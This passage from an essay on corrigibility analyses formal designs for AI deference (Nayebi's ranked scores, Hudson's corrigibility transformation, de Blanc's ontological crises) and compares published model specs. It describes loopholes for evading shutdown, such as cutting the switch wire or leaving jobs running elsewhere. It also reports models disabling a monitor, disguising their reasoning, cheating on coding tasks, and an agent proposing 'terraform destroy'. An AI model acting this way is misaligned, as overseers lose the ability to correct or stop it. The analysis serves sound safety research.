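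A certificate also covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for. If a certified agent turns out to be harmful in a new way, the platform may have given up the right to refuse it. Zhang and Xu call for monitoring and for rules on suspending agents that should not have been certified. Somebody must also be able to suspend an agent that poses a new danger before the standard changes. The platform could do this for a few days at a time, with an independent body reviewing each suspension to prevent the platform from shutting out competitors.

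The user keeps the right to stop the agent throughout, because Zhang and Xu's definition lets her withdraw her permission at any time. It helps for other parties to have this right too, because they are likely to notice different problems. A user may see that the agent has misunderstood her, a platform may see that thousands of agents are overloading its servers, and a developer may see that a new version is failing for many customers. But each additional party can also stop the agent unnecessarily. If three parties each do this independently in 2% of tasks, they will interrupt almost 6% of tasks. This may be acceptable for shopping, but not for running an electrical grid.

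An agent can affect people who have no control over it. For example, an agent in a messaging account can read what the user's friends have written, even though they never agreed to this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that such people need notice, a way to contest what the agent does, and an institution accountable for it. Notice is especially important when the danger is new to them, because they can't object to an agent they have never heard of.

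## Deference as a fixed rule instead of the result of a calculation

An AI system that calculates for itself whether people should be able to stop it will leave out whatever it hasn't thought of. In the hotel example, Rob and Alice would have traded away her power to stop a booking for a discount of 1, because neither had thought of the travel club. Suppose Rob's designers had banned such trades. Without the club, Rob and Alice would lose the discount of 1. With it, the ban would raise their average payoff by 14, from −0.8 to 13.2. The ban is therefore worth having if the designers see more than about a 7% chance that Rob is missing something like the club. The designers still have to guess that chance, but Rob doesn't.

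A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work to prevent them. In the off-switch game, a machine is corrigible only while its uncertainty about human preferences makes deferring worthwhile. Two formal designs are meant to make corrigibility a fixed requirement instead.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from the off-switch game in which each side sees only part of the situation, and lets the machine send the human a message. The machine has five scores instead of a single payoff:

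1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off, and 0 for anything else.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in how likely the machine thinks it is that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible steps.
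5. Task: the usefulness of the outcome, between −B and B.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that keep the lower-priority scores from outweighing deference. Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 100, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the deference part of the sum by 200 points. The other four scores can make up for at most 43 + 84 + 41 + 20 = 188 of those points, even if all four would be as low as possible after asking and as high as possible without asking, so the machine asks.

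Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the best policy is always to wait for approval when that option is available, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible steps. The machine pursues its task only within those limits, however reliable it thinks the human is. The confident Rob who mistook Alice's refusals for errors would therefore keep asking her, because asking is worth 36.45 and booking outright is worth only 6.

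This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and Nayebi shows that a corrigible machine can still do harm on average. Proving a benefit takes two more assumptions. Switching the machine off must not be harmful on average, and the human must be vigilant, meaning that she refuses whenever, given what she has observed, the action is worse on average than switching off. If Alice has never heard of travel clubs, she isn't vigilant in this sense, because she approves some hotels that are bad for her on average, even though she reasons correctly about everything she has in mind.

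The ranking can even make Rob do worse. When only Rob knew about the club and couldn't tell Alice, its best move was to switch itself off for a payoff of 0. Nayebi's deference score penalises that, so Rob would ask and get −1.8. If Rob can send messages, the truthfulness score doesn't require it to warn Alice, because staying silent isn't lying. Rob would still warn her for the sake of its task score, but only if that score counts the club's fees and the fixed language of its messages can describe them.

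### Learned scores and longer tasks

Developers would have to train a system to estimate these scores. For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the chance of failure by a multiple of the error in training and planning. The abstract describes the training error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error across all histories in the model. A low average error on test data doesn't show that this largest error is low, and the largest error doesn't account for situations missing from the model.

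The result for a single decision is much more useful than the results for longer tasks, where the limit also weakens quickly. If the machine gives each step 1% less weight than the one before, the limit grows by a factor of about 170 over 100 steps and 2.3 million over 1,000. Nayebi also measures the gradual loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 100 steps, the theorem shows only that the chance of an almost total loss is below about 99.5%. The theorem guarantees a net benefit over many steps only if even the worst round is as good on average as the best round possible.

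### An action that nobody classified

Suppose the machine discovers a kind of move its designers never considered. If it recognises the move as new, the move gets a deference score of 0, compared with +1 for waiting. With the weights above, waiting still scores higher, because the new move could recover at most 61 of the 100 points it loses on deference through better caution and task scores. But the multi-step proof covers only a finite list of actions, each with its own request for approval and scores. A machine that finds an action outside the list may have no way to request approval for it. Nayebi lists open-ended work, such as writing code, as an unsolved problem.

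A familiar action with an unfamiliar effect is harder to catch. Claude Code proposed "terraform destroy" before running it, and Grigorev let it go ahead. A machine with Nayebi's scores could have done the same and received the full deference score. The caution score would have helped only if the agent had realised that the old file described the live platform, and if the goals it checks had included a relevant one, such as keeping older resources running. Because the score is an average, ruining one goal out of 50 adds a penalty of only 0.02, or 0.82 points with a weight of 41. A modest gain on the task would outweigh that. To prevent this when B is 10, the designers would need a weight above 1,000, and to choose that weight they have to know the smallest penalty that matters.

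The definition of "off" is also flawed. Nayebi counts a state as "off" if the machine can reach it by switching itself off, or if the human's refusal leads to it. The switch counts as working if her refusal leads to an "off" state, which it always does by definition. Suppose the machine has cut the wire and keeps running after she refuses. Her refusal led to that state, so it counts as "off", and the switch-access score does not fall. The designers need a separate description of what being off involves, such as having no programs running on the server.

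### When a term loses its meaning

A separate description may stop making sense as the machine learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies agents whose goals refer to the states in their model of the world. If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, the old states may not appear in the new model, so its goal may no longer be well defined. The agent then has to translate the goal before it can plan. De Blanc suggests matching each new state to a mixture of old states that respond most similarly to the agent's actions, and using their values to assign a value to the new state.

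For example, suppose the original model contains one server, which is either running or stopped, and "off" means stopped. The machine then learns that it can leave jobs running on rented computers elsewhere, so its new model includes a state where the server has stopped but a job continues. This state partly resembles both "stopped" and "running". If the translation makes it 70% "stopped", leaving a job behind lowers the switch-access score by 0.3, or 12.9 points. The machine would then propose a plan that leaves a job running if this raised the task score by more than 12.9 points.

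Most people would say that the machine isn't off while the job is running. But nobody considered the question when writing the definition, so the old values don't settle it. The machine could ask its overseer what "off" should mean now, as long as it notices that the meaning has become unclear. If it automatically translates the term and carries on, she may not find out until she presses the switch.

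### Removing the reason to resist

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, instead proposes rewriting the machine's goal so that it gains nothing by resisting. In the main example, a machine has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. Left alone, the machine goes straight to the target and refuses any request to shut down. If its designers forbid refusals, it presses the button first. If they reward it for accepting, it keeps going back to the tile to trigger a request.

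Hudson's method treats shutdown as one kind of update to the machine's goal, and has three steps:

1. Let the machine refuse any update for free, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one.
2. Score each action by what it would achieve under the original goal if the machine refused all updates.
3. Reward the machine with that score as soon as it chooses, before it acts, and add a small bonus if it chooses to accept updates. Make it care only about this immediate reward.

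Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, going to the button first loses 1, the chance of a shutdown request is 50%, and the bonus is 0.1.

| What the machine does | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walks directly and refuses updates | 10 | 10 |
| Walks directly and accepts updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Presses the button first and refuses updates | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first and accepts updates | 9 | 9.1 |

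The machine's best choice is now to walk directly to the target and accept any update request on the way. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that the machine performs as well as before until the first update request. The performance result assumes that the machine's surroundings respond to its actions, not to its goal. An extended version covers machines that create other machines, but it assumes that the designers know which actions would create incorrigible ones.

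Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt also gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, because the transformation changes how a system responds to correction, not what it is trying to do. The experiment tested only a prompt, and Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to have a more robust effect.

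This method handles unforeseen ways of blocking an update better than a list of forbidden actions does. Hudson argues that designers can't list every way to block an update, so they should make all of them unattractive. If a newly discovered way to block shutdown takes any effort, the transformed machine has no reason to use it.

But the machine doesn't value people's ability to reach it either. Suppose it finds a shortcut worth 10.2 that happens to cut the cable carrying shutdown requests. With the bonus, the shortcut is worth 10.3, so the machine takes it, even though the updates it would accept can no longer arrive. Hudson acknowledges that a machine may block shutdown by accident, and that the method doesn't strictly discourage blocking it when doing so loses the machine nothing. For the same reason, a transformed Rob would take the discount of 1 and give up Alice's later chance to call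 a stop. Under Nayebi's ranking, Rob would refuse the discount if the definition of a working switch were repaired and covered payments, since losing the switch would then take away 43 points.

The method also applies only to updates that arrive through designated channels. In one of Hudson's experiments, the machine is meant to disable a shutdown tile that isn't a designated channel. This sensibly protects against strangers, but a stranger may be the first to notice an unforeseen danger. For example, Alice's bank might spot the travel club before she does.

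### Whether control needs less foresight than values

A defender of fixed rules can reply that such rules still require much less foresight than a complete statement of human values. To book well for Alice, Rob needs the right value for travel clubs and everything else a booking could lead to, but to preserve her control, it only needs to know whether she can still stop it. Designers can also require approval for every unfamiliar action, which takes a list of familiar actions rather than a list of dangers. *The Veto Variable* gives another reason to protect control separately. Even a machine that has the correct goal of human welfare, and is sure of that goal, might weaken people's power to overrule it, since doing so need not hurt anyone.

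The reply is convincing for shutdown, because stopping a machine involves much the same thing whatever the machine was doing. It is less convincing for control more broadly. An AI system could leave every switch working and still persuade its overseer never to use one, or make itself so useful that she can't do without it. A definition of control that mentions only switches would not cover these cases.

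### What developers have published

AI developers have begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec in October 2026. Where instructions don't cover a situation, OpenAI wants models to use good judgement while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases that people didn't fully anticipate, but one that privately decides what they really want substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should therefore point out consequences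 the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

Under a fixed rule of deference, a model accepts correction whether or not it agrees. According to Mowshowitz, a new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. They should also report disagreements, signs of misalignment and evidence that someone has compromised their oversight. OpenAI had already explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it gives its models. A model without that goal has one less reason to resist a correction it thinks is bad for humanity.

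The document offers less protection against outcomes nobody has thought of. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. An unforeseen consequence therefore matters only if the action crosses one of those boundaries. Users can now also override the principle that models should control and communicate side effects, which Mowshowitz regrets. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

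In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document that aims to keep people in meaningful control and will guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. This makes it clear what a model should do when a rule blocks its task. The ranking alone would not have stopped Claude Code, because no rule stood in its way when it proposed the destroy command.

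Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document that explains the company's reasons at length and plays a central part in training. The January 2026 text mostly relies on Claude's values and judgement where it gives no specific guidance, but it makes an exception for oversight. Claude may disagree with a correction, say so, and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning to the contrary.

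The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions. They restrict Claude's own actions rather than giving it outcomes to bring about, so Claude can always obey all of them by declining to act. Following them takes less foresight than pursuing a goal would, although stopping partway through a task can do damage.

| | When instructions run out | Does accepting correction depend on the model's judgement? |
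|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work out what people intend, mention what they may have missed, and let them decide | No, but the model should report disagreement and compromised oversight |
| Microsoft (draft) | Put human control before finishing the task | No, the model must accept shutdown |
| Anthropic | Use judgement, guided by the constitution's values and reasons | No, but the model may decline to take part in what it thinks is wrong |

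Anthropic distinguishes accepting a stop from carrying out an instruction, which fits the earlier result that a promise to stop is more dependable than a promise to obey every order. All three companies still need their models to judge whether an order to stop comes from someone entitled to give it. The documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

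### When the overseer is wrong, compromised or unaware

A fixed rule makes a machine defer even when it is right and the overseer is wrong. In Neth's hotel example, a rule that Rob must always ask Alice loses about 0.3 if she errs 2% of the time. If Alice knows about travel clubs and Rob doesn't, the same rule gains about 30. The rule is therefore worth having if the designers see more than about a 1% chance that she knows something like this. But if Alice answers at random, asking is worth only 20, and the rule loses half the value of the booking. A rule that made a driverless car obey a toddler could be far worse. Designers have to decide whose orders count, and for which decisions, before they fix the rule.

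An attacker who takes over the overseer's account can do little harm if the rule only requires the machine to stop when told and stopping is safe. But if the rule also requires the machine to accept updates, the attacker can give it a new goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that someone could use updates to turn a broadly beneficial goal into one that serves private interests, and it calls for care over who may send updates and which ones.

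Anthropic's constitution partly addresses the risk that a fixed rule of deference would make Claude obey someone with no right to control it. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist shutdown or retraining. A thief would get less help but could still try to retrain the model. Someone could also fake the evidence to make Claude stop working for its real overseers.

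Checking a machine after an attack is also difficult. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary altered machine will ever misbehave. Checks over a limited number of steps are feasible, but they test the machine in an environment somebody has described, so they can miss dangers the description leaves out.

A rule that the machine must ask first gives only partial protection if the overseer is as unaware as the machine, as in the travel club example. The rule should therefore also preserve her power to stop the machine later. When stopping it would be too late, Alice needs a precaution that works even if nobody notices the problem, such as a low spending limit on the card Rob uses.
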